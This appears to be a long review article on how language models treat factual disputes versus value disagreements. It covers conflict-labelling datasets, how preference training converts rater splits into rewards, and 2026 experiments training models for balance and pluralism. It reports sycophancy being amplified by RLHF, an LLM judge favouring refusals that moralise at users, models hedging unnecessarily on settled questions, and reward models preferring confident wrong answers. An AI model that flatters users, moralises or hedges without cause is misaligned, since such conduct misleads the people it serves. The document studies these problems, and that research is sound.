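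One reason is that the models have probably seen one account far more often than the other. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of documents supporting the rarer account in the researchers' collection went with a rise of about 15 percentage points in recall of both accounts. This is only a correlation, because the researchers couldn't see what each model had trained on. But it suggests that an assistant may fail to mention a dispute because it has learned little about the other side. Rewarding it for acknowledging disputes wouldn't supply the missing information, though a web search might.

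Here reasoning helped some of the large models. It raised complete recall by 14 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but slightly lowered it for the two smallest models in Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family. This doesn't have to conflict with Fane and Surdeanu's result, because longer reasoning can help a model recall a second account but can also lead it to settle on one account as right and drop the other. Pan and colleagues describe two cases in which a model dropped an account this way.

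Sometimes an assistant should pick one account. The researchers' example is Mother Teresa's date of birth, which one website gives as 26 August 1910 and another as 27 August. She was baptised on the 27th, which probably explains the second date. An assistant that gave the 26th and explained the confusion would get full marks, but so would one that listed both dates as equally likely. An assistant that gave only the 26th would get credit for half the answer. The researchers acknowledge that some accounts may be errors in the sources.

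### Labelling the reason for a conflict

*DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) introduces CONFLICTS, a dataset of 458 search queries with about nine web pages each, labeled by whether the pages conflict and why. Two annotators labeled each query independently and then discussed their differences, and a third reviewed the result. Each label comes with a description of how an assistant should respond.

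| Label | Queries | Example | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | "When did the Titanic set sail?" | A direct answer without added doubt |
| Complementary information | 115 | "Is public transportation faster than driving in cities?" | The answers combined, not framed as a debate |
| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | 115 | "Are humans fundamentally good or evil?" | A neutral summary of the debate |
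| Outdated information | 62 | "How many countries have recognized same-sex marriage?" | The most recent answer |
| Misinformation | 5 | "When did season 5 of prison break come out?" | The correct answer, ignoring the false source |

In CONFLICTS, unlike DELPHI, only some disagreements are a reason to present several views. If one page is out of date or wrong, the assistant should prefer the others. To separate complementary answers from conflicting ones, the annotators asked whether one person could reasonably agree with all of them. For example, "the bus is faster" and "the car is faster" are complementary if they describe different cities.

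But the label "conflicting opinions or research outcomes" covers both open empirical questions and value questions. Besides human nature, Cattan and colleagues apply it to whether paracetamol works better than a placebo and to where the hot dog came from. Better trials could settle the paracetamol question, at least for a particular kind of pain, but no trial will show whether people are fundamentally good. The expected answer in each case is a neutral summary, which suits a clash of values but can mislead when one side of a scientific dispute has a large, careful trial and the other has three small ones.

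A newer classification has the same gap. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) uses a clear test to separate outdated claims from misinformation, which is whether the claim was ever true. But it defines "perspective" conflicts as incompatible stances on the same question, which covers both disagreements about values, such as the ethics of eating meat, and disagreements about facts, such as why the dinosaurs died out.

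Other disputes are about the meaning of words. *A Benchmark for the Detection of Metalinguistic Disagreements* (2025) had nine models check 250 statements from Wikidata against summaries of Wikipedia articles. The models rejected 25% of the statements on average, and about two-fifths of those rejections were disagreements about what a word meant rather than about the facts. CONFLICTS treats such cases as complementary information. For example, King Fahd International in Saudi Arabia is the biggest airport by area, while Atlanta's is the busiest by passengers, and the assistant should mention both.

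The labels would better distinguish factual uncertainty from disagreement about values if they recorded what could settle each question.

| Question | Existing label | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| "Does God exist?" | Controversial (Sun and colleagues) | People dispute this too |
| "What breed of dogs are most cheerful?" | Opposing opinions, weak emotion (Sun and colleagues) | A definition of "cheerful", then observation |
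| "Is it ever okay to harm someone for no reason?" | Opposing opinions unlikely (Sun and colleagues) | No observation, but hardly anyone disagrees |
| How many monks know the recipe for Chartreuse? | Contradictory (Hou and colleagues) | Asking the monks |
| "Is paracetamol more effective than placebo?" | Conflicting opinions or research outcomes (Cattan and colleagues) | Trials for each kind of pain |
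| "Are humans fundamentally good or evil?" | Conflicting opinions or research outcomes (Cattan and colleagues) | Not observation alone |

The last column takes more thought to fill in than a controversy score, and annotators would sometimes disagree about it. But the assistant can use it to decide what to say next, such as "a larger trial would help" or "this depends on what you mean by cheerful".

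### Can models recognise the reason?

In the original CONFLICTS experiments, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did best at naming the type of conflict, with 65.3% accuracy. When it answered the queries without naming a type, with reasoning switched on, it gave the expected kind of answer to only 36.2% of those about conflicting opinions or research. It tended to present one viewpoint, or several with a strong bias towards one. When it failed on queries where the sources agreed or some were out of date, it was often because it hedged unnecessarily.

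Telling the model the correct type raised its score on the disputed queries to 87.9%. Having it predict the type first raised that score to 73.3%, but lowered its score on queries without a conflict from 78.4% to 74.7%.

Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments with newer models in *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*. Gemini 3.8 Flash named the type correctly for 70.0% of 406 queries, and letting it think for longer reduced this to 66.7%. Progress on this task has been slower than on mathematics or programming. The labels may be part of the reason, since the boundary between complementary and conflicting answers is often subtle.

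The new results also cast doubt on how badly models originally answered disputed queries. Gemini 2.5 Flash, this time without reasoning, gave the expected kind of answer to 82.4% of them without any hint about the type. Much of the difference from 36.2% probably comes from the automatic judge, which Khatri and colleagues found was more generous than the original one. They also used a second judge, and the two judges gave conflicting results on whether predicting the type improved the answers. The accuracy of the labels is firmer evidence because it was measured directly against human annotations.

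They tried replacing the choice among five labels with a series of yes/no questions, including whether all the answers could be correct. Jev, a small classifier, often answered yes to that question when opinions conflicted, so it labelled 89 of 102 such queries as complementary. Those labels were wrong by the dataset's standards, but the yes answers resemble Kölbel's idea of faultless disagreement. Jev did much better when asked whether the topic was contested. Anyone writing labels for value questions should probably avoid asking whether both sides could be correct, because the answer depends on a theory of what makes a value judgement correct.

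The researchers also took 96 queries whose sources agreed and rewrote one page for each to give a false answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash correctly attributed the conflict to misinformation in 52% of cases. With the original pages, which agreed, it still reported some kind of conflict 25% of the time. An assistant that relied on these labels would sometimes hedge on a question whose sources all gave the same answer.

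### Sorting claims into facts and values

Some datasets label facts and values separately. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025) uses 4,407 short statements, 1,602 labeled "fact" and 2,805 labeled "opinion". For example, "The Pope is the leader of the Catholic Church" is labeled a fact, and "Never go on trips with anyone you do not love" an opinion. More than 2,000 people each rated 50 of the statements, saying whether they agreed and whether they thought most other people would.

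The researchers combined the replies into a score from 0 to 100%. For "Experience is imperative to run a country", 19 of 22 people agreed, which gives a consensus of 73% on a scale where an even split is 0 and unanimity is 100%. Of the 22 people, 95% correctly predicted that most people would agree. The score is the geometric mean of the two figures, √(0.73 × 0.95), or about 83%.

Facts scored only 9.4 points higher than opinions on average, so agreement is a weak clue to whether a statement is about facts or values. People agree on many value judgements and disagree about many facts, and a dataset that identifies disputes by how many people disagree will mix factual disputes with disputes about values.

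Labeling every claim either "fact" or "opinion" also gives annotators no way to mark a claim as mixed. The statement about running a country depends on how inexperienced leaders have performed, which historians could study, and on how good a government has to be to count as acceptable. The label "fact" doesn't show whether the evidence has settled the matter, either.

Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, added a category for policy. They studied 2,262 posts from ChangeMyView, a forum on the website Reddit where people explain an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes the writer's view, the writer marks it with a special symbol. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 sorted the posts by their main claim:

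- 28.0% defended a claim of fact, which evidence could in principle decide.
- 44.7% defended a claim of value.
- 27.3% defended a policy.

Eight models then read a post and a reply, and judged whether the reply had changed the writer's mind. They agreed with the writers only slightly more than chance, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.08 and 0.18 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The type of claim made no measurable difference.

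These results don't show that models handle facts and values equally well, because the models did so badly on every type of claim that there was little room for a difference to appear. The task was also to predict persuasion, and a model could fail at that even if it could identify which claims were about values. Each post had only one label, so a post arguing that a tax is unfair because it hurts the poor would count as a value claim even if the dispute was about who pays the tax.

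Every post in the dataset received at least one reply that changed the writer's mind without further discussion, including about 1,000 posts that defended a value claim. These writers had asked for counterarguments, so they were probably easier to persuade than most people. Some may have changed their minds because they learned a fact, as Stevenson's account allows, and others because a reply showed them a consideration they had overlooked. Either way, an assistant that recognises a value question shouldn't stop at "people disagree about this", because it can also offer facts and arguments that might change the user's mind.

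## What preference training does to facts and values

Preference training rarely uses labels that explain why people disagree. The comparisons used to train a reward model show which answer a rater chose but not why, so the model's scores can fail to distinguish facts from values even if every rater is careful and honest.

### From votes to a score

Most reward models use a formula for paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

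P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards, or scores, of the two answers, and e is about 2.718. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, and as r_A rises further above r_B, it climbs towards 100% along an S-shaped curve called the logistic function.

During training, the reward model adjusts its scores to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. If 60% of raters prefer A, the best gap is the one for which the formula gives 60%:

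r_A − r_B = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

Suppose the question is "Does the measles vaccine cause autism?" Answer A is "No", answer B is that the studies point both ways, and 40% of raters choose B because they have the facts wrong. Now suppose the question is whether a parent's freedom to refuse matters more than other children's safety. Answer A puts safety first, answer B puts freedom first, and 40% choose B because they care more about freedom. The reward gap between A and B is 0.41 in both cases. A developer would want to correct the minority's votes on the vaccine question, but there may be no mistake to correct on the question about freedom.

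Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more likely. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the ideal result of this step. Training multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(β × reward), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 100%. The number β measures how hard training pushes the assistant towards high scores. With a gap of 0.41, training multiplies the odds of A over B by 1.5 to the power β. An assistant that was equally likely to give either answer would change as follows:

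| β | Chance of answer A after training |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 5 | 88% |
| 10 | 98% |

When β is 1, the assistant copies the split among the raters. When β is 10, it almost always gives the majority's answer. That works well for the question about autism as long as most raters are right. But on the question about freedom, the assistant takes the majority's side nearly every time, even if only 60% of raters hold that view.

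Many developers also simplify the votes before training. Halpern and colleagues report that developers often keep only the majority's choice for each pair and treat the other votes as noise. A 60/40 split then looks the same as a unanimous vote.

### What more votes can and can't reveal

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) proved in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that an even split in anonymous either/or votes is compatible with three different situations. Every rater might be wavering, half might always choose A while the other half always choose B, or nobody might have a preference but the form might require a choice. Collecting more votes of the same kind wouldn't show which situation produced the split, even if the number of votes were unlimited.

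Researchers can let raters decline to choose, to see how many have no preference, and ask the same rater twice, to see whether the disagreement is stable. In the 60/40 example, two different raters will disagree 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time. If the split is stable, a rater who sees the same pair again will always make the same choice. If instead every rater has a 60% chance of choosing A each time, raters will also contradict themselves 48% of the time.

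But someone who firmly believes that vaccines cause autism will repeat their choice as reliably as someone who puts freedom first. Repeating a question can therefore show whether a view is stable, but not whether it comes from a factual mistake or from values. To find that out, a developer has to ask raters for their reasons or check the facts independently.

Raters' inconsistency can still change the labels considerably. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent raters from existing datasets of human feedback. This reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The remaining raters weren't necessarily right, since people can be consistently wrong.

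### What raters disagree about

Disagreements in real training data are often about neither facts nor values. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets in which several people had compared the same answers. Raters diverged on 39% of about 10,000 pairs in MultiPref and 24% of about 12,000 in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs where they had at most slight preferences. The researchers then read samples of these pairs and identified ten causes of disagreement, more than one of which can apply to the same pair.

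| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Layout | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal over safety | 16% | 0% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
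| Refusal over what the model can do | 4% | 4% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from raters' individual preferences rather than their mistakes, but these preferences are mostly about length and presentation. The refusal category comes closest to disagreement about values. In one case, raters had to choose between an answer that rejected physical discipline for pets and one that listed acceptable methods. The error category comes closest to the misread fact in the 60/40 example, because raters may miss an error or disagree about how much it matters.

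When a rater chooses an answer for its style, the choice also affects what the model learns about content. In one example, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. The first answer was a 356-word list of considerations, and the second was a 53-word explanation that it depends on personal preference. A rater who chose the second because it was short would also reward the assistant for treating the question as a matter of taste. A rater could likewise choose an answer for its brevity and reward the assistant for wrongly calling a settled question a matter of opinion.

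According to the formula, the gap between two scores should be smaller when raters are more divided. Zhang and colleagues tested whether small gaps identified the pairs of answers that strongly divided people. On their measure, guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. Bradley–Terry models trained on majority votes scored 0.46 on one dataset and 0.48 on the other. Models trained on every individual vote did no better, scoring 0.44 and 0.49. The formula describes what happens with many votes on the same two answers, but these pairs had only three to five raters each, and the models had to score pairs they hadn't seen.

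Some developers replace human raters with a language model. Zhang and colleagues tested one such model on pairs of responses from MultiPref. It preferred one response in 74% of the pairs where people disagreed and 73% of the pairs where they agreed. When people disagreed about two refusals, the model chose the one that criticised the user's request or morals 65% of the time and the other 25% of the time, so an assistant trained on its judgments could learn to moralise.

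Making raters choose a winner can also hide that they would accept both answers. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to accept or reject each of three answers to a prompt, with three people judging each prompt. For 79% of the 107 prompts, a majority accepted at least two answers. This is close to what chance would produce, since participants accepted 65% of all answers, and accepting answers at random at that rate would have given about 80%.

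The researchers give the example of Malaysia's independence, which can refer to the Federation of Malaya's independence in 1957 or the formation of Malaysia in 1963. A reward model that learned to prefer one date would train an assistant to leave out the other, even though both are correct and the question doesn't involve values.

### Compromise answers and confident wording

A request usually has more than two possible answers. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proved that, when raters differ in ways the data don't record, Bradley–Terry training combines their votes by the Borda count, which ranks each answer by its average chance of beating another answer. Halpern and colleagues explain that this rule favours answers that many people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate.

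Suppose raters rank three answers to the question about vaccines and autism like this:

| Share of raters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | "No" | "People disagree" | "Yes" |
| 35% | "Yes" | "People disagree" | "No" |
| 20% | "People disagree" | "No" | "Yes" |

"No" beats "People disagree" with 45% of raters and beats "Yes" with 65%, for an average of 55%. "People disagree" beats "No" with 55% and "Yes" with 65%, for an average of 60%. The evasive answer therefore gets the highest reward, although only a fifth of raters put it first.

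The same votes would give a good result on a value question. If the three answers were "Safety comes first", "Freedom comes first" and "People weigh these differently", the third could win in the same way, and it would be the right choice. The reward model would have learned to score the compromise highest both times, but not that a compromise was appropriate only for the value question.

On open empirical questions, the problem is instead that raters and reward models both tend to prefer confident answers. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that people preferred more assertive answers and gave too little weight to factual errors in their overall scores. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that reward models favoured answers that came with a high confidence score.

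*One Bias After Another* (2026) found that the bias persisted. Every reward model tested preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same wrong answer with a hedge. When the correct answer was the hedged one, their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. This bias would discourage an honest "I'm not sure" about magnesium and sleep, but it might not discourage "People disagree" about autism, because an assistant can say that with complete confidence.

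Raters may also prefer answers that agree with the user. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows how this preference can become a higher reward for endorsing a user's false belief, which training then amplifies. The size of the effect depends partly on how the model answered before training. With a reward gap of 0.41 in favour of agreeing and β, which sets the strength of training, at 1, a model that endorsed the belief half the time would do so 60% of the time, but one that endorsed it 1% of the time would reach only 1.5%. Weak training of this kind therefore has little effect when a model already answers a settled factual question correctly almost every time. If β were 10, however, the 1% would become 37%. Answers are easier to shift on questions where they were divided before training, which probably include many open questions and questions about values.

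### Training a reward model on facts alone

A developer worried that human preferences mix facts with values might try to train a reward model on facts alone. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) did this in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, then checked how the models scored political statements.

The first test used three existing reward models that other developers had trained on ordinary human preferences. All three gave higher average scores to left-leaning statements than to right-leaning ones. But those preferences covered helpfulness, harmlessness and truth together, so the result couldn't show which of these qualities caused the difference.

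The researchers therefore trained their own reward models to score true statements above false ones. They used four datasets:

- TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions
- FEVER, which contains claims about people, places and other subjects from Wikipedia
- SciQ, a set of science questions
- 4,000 obvious facts and falsehoods that they generated with GPT-4 and Google's Gemini

They trained three models from the open Pythia family, with 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, on each of the four datasets. They trained each of the 12 combinations five times, using a different split of the data each time. None of the models had previously been trained on human preferences.

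For the political test, GPT-3.5 wrote 13,855 pairs of statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning position on the same topic. In one pair, the left-leaning statement is that a woman should have the right to choose an abortion, and the right-leaning one is that abortion should be illegal. The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations, and larger models usually leaned further left.

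### Where the lean might come from

The researchers looked for political content in the truthfulness datasets, the most obvious explanation for the result, and found little. They searched for political keywords and read the matches by hand. About 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of each of the other datasets was political, such as 35 SciQ items about climate change. A second search with GPT-3.5, on 1,000 examples from each dataset, also found little. Before training the models, they removed the political items they had found, so the 11 out of 12 result was obtained without those items. These searches could still miss facts that favour one side without mentioning politics.

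Style could also explain the lean. If false statements used "not" more often than true ones, and right-leaning statements used it more often than left-leaning ones, a model could score right-leaning statements lower because of that word alone. To test this, Fulay and colleagues trained a much simpler model that used only sequences of up to three words. On the generated facts, its lean was similar to that of the larger models, so style may well explain that part of the result. On the other three datasets, its results didn't clearly match theirs. Simple word patterns are therefore unlikely to explain most of the lean, but a large model can also respond to tone and other features that a three-word model can't detect.

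The lean might also come from pretraining. If Pythia's training text often put accurate statements near left-leaning opinions, training a model to favour accurate statements could make it favour those opinions too. Fulay and colleagues mention that a model may learn during pretraining how politicised some issues are, but they didn't test this explanation. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found that reward models built on Meta's Llama scored words such as "freedom" and "success" relatively highly, while those built on Google's Gemma favoured words such as "love" and "friends". The difference remained when they trained both kinds on identical preference data. This makes the pretraining explanation more plausible because it shows that values can carry over from pretraining into a reward model, but it doesn't show that they did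 so in Pythia.

Finally, many of the political statements contain factual claims. For example, a left-leaning statement that investing in clean energy will create jobs is paired with a right-leaning statement that clean energy subsidies distort the market. A model that had learned something about truth might reasonably score these differently. The researchers checked that the statements had the intended political leanings, but they didn't separate factual claims from value claims, so the experiment can't show which of the two the models were judging.

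Fulay and colleagues' estimates of how the lean varied across issues give some evidence. They imply the following average gaps for the models trained on truthfulness, where a negative number means that the right-leaning statements scored higher.

| Topic | Lead of the left-leaning statements |
|---|---|
| Labour unions | 0.23 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | 0.12 |
| Renewable energy | 0.11 |
| Climate change | 0.07 |
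| Taxation | −0.03 |
| Death penalty | −0.15 |

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, even the largest of these gaps means preferring the left-leaning statement only about 56% of the time. The gaps also don't consistently grow with the strength of the scientific evidence. The gap is smaller for climate change, where one side more often denies a settled fact, than for labour unions, where much of the argument is about values.

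### What follows about truth and politics

In *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, Hagendorff (2025) argues for the much stronger conclusion that models trained to be harmless and honest must lean left. He cites Fulay and colleagues in support, and thinks they probably got their result because accepting the scientific consensus on subjects such as climate change puts a model closer to the liberal position.

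An honest assistant has to contradict anyone who denies a settled fact, so if one party does this more often, the assistant will contradict that party more often. But this doesn't tell us how much power unions should have or whether the state should execute murderers. The experiment shows that training on facts can change how a model scores opinions it was never trained on, but it doesn't show that the opinions the model favours are true. On the death penalty, for example, the models trained on truth scored the right-leaning statements higher, which isn't evidence that the death penalty is justified.

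The researchers also didn't train an assistant with these reward models, so they couldn't measure how much of the lean would appear in its answers. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on newer models. Studies of released models find similar patterns, but those models have had many other kinds of training too. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) found a bias towards left-leaning German parties that was strongest in larger models. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found a left lean in six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the models' answers moved to the right when the person asking was a conservative Republican.

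The choice of test can also affect whether a reward model appears left-leaning. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven open reward models with Americans' answers to opinion surveys. The models best matched people from the South and people with less formal education, which does not fit the usual picture of left-wing bias. Yet one of the seven, UltraRM, was also among the three existing models that favoured left-leaning statements in tests by Fulay and colleagues.

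A better experiment would train several base models on the same facts and use political statements that contain only values. It could also borrow a control from AlDahoul and Zaki's *From Leniency to Suspicion* (2026), which studied whether a person's job affects how models judge the truth of that person's posts. Training can change a model's reactions to almost anything, so they also measured how much training changed its reactions to star signs and favourite colours. They counted an effect of job only if it was larger than these meaningless changes.

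One comparison used two models built from the same base version of Llama. One received Meta's own further training, and the other was trained with an open recipe called Tülu 3. Suspicion of people in lower-status jobs increased only in the second, by less than one percentage point. In another model trained with a similar recipe, the change appeared during supervised fine-tuning, before any training on preferences. A political lean could arise at that stage too, so a developer who looked only at the raters' votes might miss its source.

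## Experiments in training models to handle disputed questions

Some researchers now train models on disputed questions instead of relying on ordinary preference votes. They may reward a model for treating left and right alike, for covering many views, or for matching its confidence to how much people agree. Each reward suits some questions and could do harm on others. For example, rewarding a model for covering many views makes sense for a question about parental freedom but could teach false balance on vaccine safety. Of five such experiments from 2026, only one includes accuracy on questions with known answers among its main results, and that part of the study used a separate model trained on arithmetic.

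### Treating left and right alike

Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, tried to remove slants that readers can notice only by comparing answers. For example, when they asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to criticise Christianity, it listed ten kinds of harm, but when they asked it to criticise Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" and criticised particular laws and movements instead.

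The researchers took about 1,000 topics from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues and had a language model keep the roughly 500 with a clear left and right side in Western politics. From these they made 500 one-sided requests, such as "Tell me how good stricter gun control laws are for public safety", and 500 open ones of the form "Tell me about" a topic. They then trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same request, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

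Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the answers. For one-sided requests, it gave high scores to answers that made the requested case with specific evidence, and low scores to refusals, heavy hedging and lectures. For open requests, it compared each answer with two others that it had written earlier, one with a hidden left-wing slant and one with a hidden right-wing slant. The reward was highest midway between them. To stop the model from seeming balanced by saying nothing, the researchers multiplied the score for balance by a score for substance, which gives these rewards:

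| Answer to an open request | Only lists facts or views | Reaches a vague conclusion | Reaches a supported judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| Somewhat left or right | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Strongly left or right | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Training raised the model's score for similar framing of left-wing and right-wing topics from 20.9% to 61.5%, and its score for helpfulness from 51.6% to 95.1%. The best released model tested, Grok 4.1 Fast, scored 47.4% and 87.6%. GPT-5.5 judged these results and was not the judge used in training, so the gains weren't limited to the training judge. The trained model also came first on average under three other judges.

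Instructions without training had less effect. Giving Claude Opus 4.7 Anthropic's published instructions on even-handedness raised its framing score from 39.3% to 50.8% but lowered its helpfulness score from 64.3% to 52.4%.

The reward scheme is poorly suited to value questions. If a user says "Tell me about abortion", a fair summary of both sides that offers no judgement gets no reward, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules recommend something close to that. A somewhat slanted answer with a firm judgement gets a reward of 6, while a balanced one that ends by calling the issue complex gets 4. The judge accepts qualified conclusions, so a model could explain which considerations matter most without taking a side. But the scheme pushes the model towards giving verdicts on questions that evidence can't settle.

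On settled questions, the correct answer may not lie midway between two political slants. Suppose the left-wing answer about climate change stresses that people are causing it, and the right-wing one stresses how uncertain some forecasts are. Both could be accurate, but an answer halfway between them might give the uncertainty more space than it deserves. As precautions, the researchers told Gemini not to include false claims in the slanted answers, listed false balance among the 38 forms of manipulation the judge should look for, and dropped purely scientific topics. But topics involving settled facts remained, since one of their sample requests asks how bad climate change denial is for the planet.

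The test has a similar weakness. One of its 50 pairs is veganism and the carnivore diet, and the judge looks for any difference in how the model treats them. If the medical evidence is better for one diet, an honest model should treat them differently, and may score lower for doing so.

Phan and colleagues say that their method preserves consensus positions, but they didn't test this. They could have asked the model about vaccines and autism, or given it TruthfulQA, before and after training. Such a test matters more because training for balance also changed the model's policy preferences, so it might change its answers about facts too. On a scale where Bernie Sanders scores −11.4 and Donald Trump 9.7, the model moved from −8.1 to −5.0, though nobody had trained it to choose between policies.

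### Telling the model how its training examples are slanted

Developers can't always get balanced training data. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could learn from slanted examples without becoming slanted itself if each example had a label describing its slant.

They generated 3,240 new pairs of political requests and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each request from one of four editorial positions, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. They then fine-tuned one copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on these answers without labels, one with correct labels, and one with shuffled labels, so that a conservative article might be marked progressive. The shuffled version shows whether any benefit comes from what the labels mean or just from the extra text in the prompt.

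After training, the researchers gave the models a label, "UNBIASED", that none of the training examples had carried. They used 1,350 new pairs from Anthropic's Paired Prompts test to measure even-handedness, which means responding to requests from opposing political sides with equal quality, engagement and care.

| Version of the model | Even-handed | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with correct labels | 64.8% | 0.5% |
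| Trained without labels | 49.8% | 3.8% |
| Trained with shuffled labels | 49.4% | 3.5% |
| No further training | 82.0% | 8.7% |

The correct labels helped and the shuffled ones didn't, so the model had learned something from the labels' meaning. But the correct labels undid less than half of the damage from the slanted examples. A developer who could avoid the slanted examples would do better to leave the model as it was, although it would refuse more often. Claude Haiku 4.5 did the grading, and Harris and colleagues warn that it may favour text in the style of the closely related model that wrote the training answers.

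It is unclear how such a model would respond to the "UNBIASED" label on a settled question. Every label in its training data named a political position, so it might have learned that "unbiased" means halfway between progressive and conservative. That could produce false balance on whether vaccines cause autism if one side's articles cast doubt on the science. But the word "unbiased" also appeared many times in the model's pretraining data, where it often means faithful to the evidence. Testing the model on a few dozen settled questions that divide the parties would have shown which meaning it used.

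The researchers did test accuracy in a second experiment, using one-digit sums and a different model, Qwen2.5-7B. A user proposed an answer to each sum, and the model had to say whether it was right. When the user was wrong, the model received a reward of 1 for saying so. The reward for agreeing ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, depending on how easily the imagined evaluator was swayed, so agreeing with a wrong answer could be rewarded more than correcting it. The researchers stated in each prompt how suggestible the evaluator was, and at the end they described one who couldn't be swayed at all.

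The model trained with correct labels accepted 21.6% of wrong sums, compared with 47.9% for the one trained without labels. Its overall accuracy was 73.8%, compared with 51.5%. These figures are averages. The method worked well in six of nine training runs and failed in the other three.

This check covers settled questions but not the political model, which might have become less accurate as it became more even-handed. The arithmetic reward would also be harmful on value questions. If a developer wrote an answer key that put safety above parental freedom, a model facing a "strict" evaluator would learn to tell people who put freedom first that they were wrong.

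### Rewarding answers that cover many views

Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained small models to present, without being asked, the range of reasonable views on a question. An answer that does this shows Overton pluralism, named after the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society finds acceptable at a given time.

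The researchers prepared 31,028 everyday moral situations from the ValuePrism collection. A language model had written several views on each situation, and people had reviewed them. Many of the views repeated others in different words, so the researchers removed the duplicates. They then discarded the 247 situations with only one or two views left. For the 3,284 with three or four, they had another model write extra views, which people checked. Every remaining situation then had at least five views.

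Before using reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned each model on about 16,000 examples that listed several views and then summarised them. The main reward during reinforcement learning was coverage, the share of the reference views that the model's list included. To calculate coverage, a program identifies sentences that express the same view in different words. It converts each sentence into a set of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures how similar the sets are.

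Suppose the question is about a parent's freedom to refuse a vaccine, and there are three reference views. These similarity scores are invented.

| Model's sentence | Parents' freedom | Other children's safety | The child's own interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Parents should decide" | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| "The state shouldn't force treatment" | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| "Classmates need protection" | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

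The program pairs a sentence with a reference only if each is the other's best match and their score is above a threshold of 0.6. It pairs "Parents should decide" with "Parents' freedom" and removes both, then pairs "Classmates need protection" with the reference on safety. The remaining sentence scores only 0.35 against the child's interests, so the program leaves it unmatched, and coverage is two out of three. If the program matched each sentence to its closest reference, the first two sentences would both match "Parents' freedom", and the model would seem to have made three successful matches.

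A smaller reward for uniqueness discourages repetition. Without it, one model's answers kept getting longer during training while its coverage stayed about the same. The strict matching mattered more. On situations with five reference views, 88.0% of that model's answers passed the researchers' test of agreement with the references after training with strict matching, compared with 56.3% after training with the simpler matching.

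The best model, Qwen3-8B, averaged 47.2 out of 100 on a measure of how well its answers expressed the reference views. Before this training, it scored 27.3 even when told to give several views, and GPT-5.4 scored 39.2 with the same kind of instruction. On OP-Bench, a test made by other researchers, GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher than the trained model, 0.441 to 0.428. The trained model's lead on the first test is probably partly due to its having learned from the same collection.

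These models were never trained on a question with only one reasonable answer. Situations with one or two views might have taught them when to stop adding views, but the researchers had removed those for lacking diversity. The reward wouldn't have taught them this anyway. Suppose the only reference view on vaccines and autism is that there is no link. A model that gives only this view gets full marks for coverage and uniqueness, but so does a model that adds four different false theories, because the coverage score falls only when the model omits a reference view.

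Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, describe a second measure that would catch the problem. This measure, validity, is the share of the model's views that match a reference view. The plain answer about vaccines scores 100%, while the one with four added theories scores 20%. Of the 70 works they reviewed, only four on Overton pluralism met their criteria for being grounded in evidence about people.

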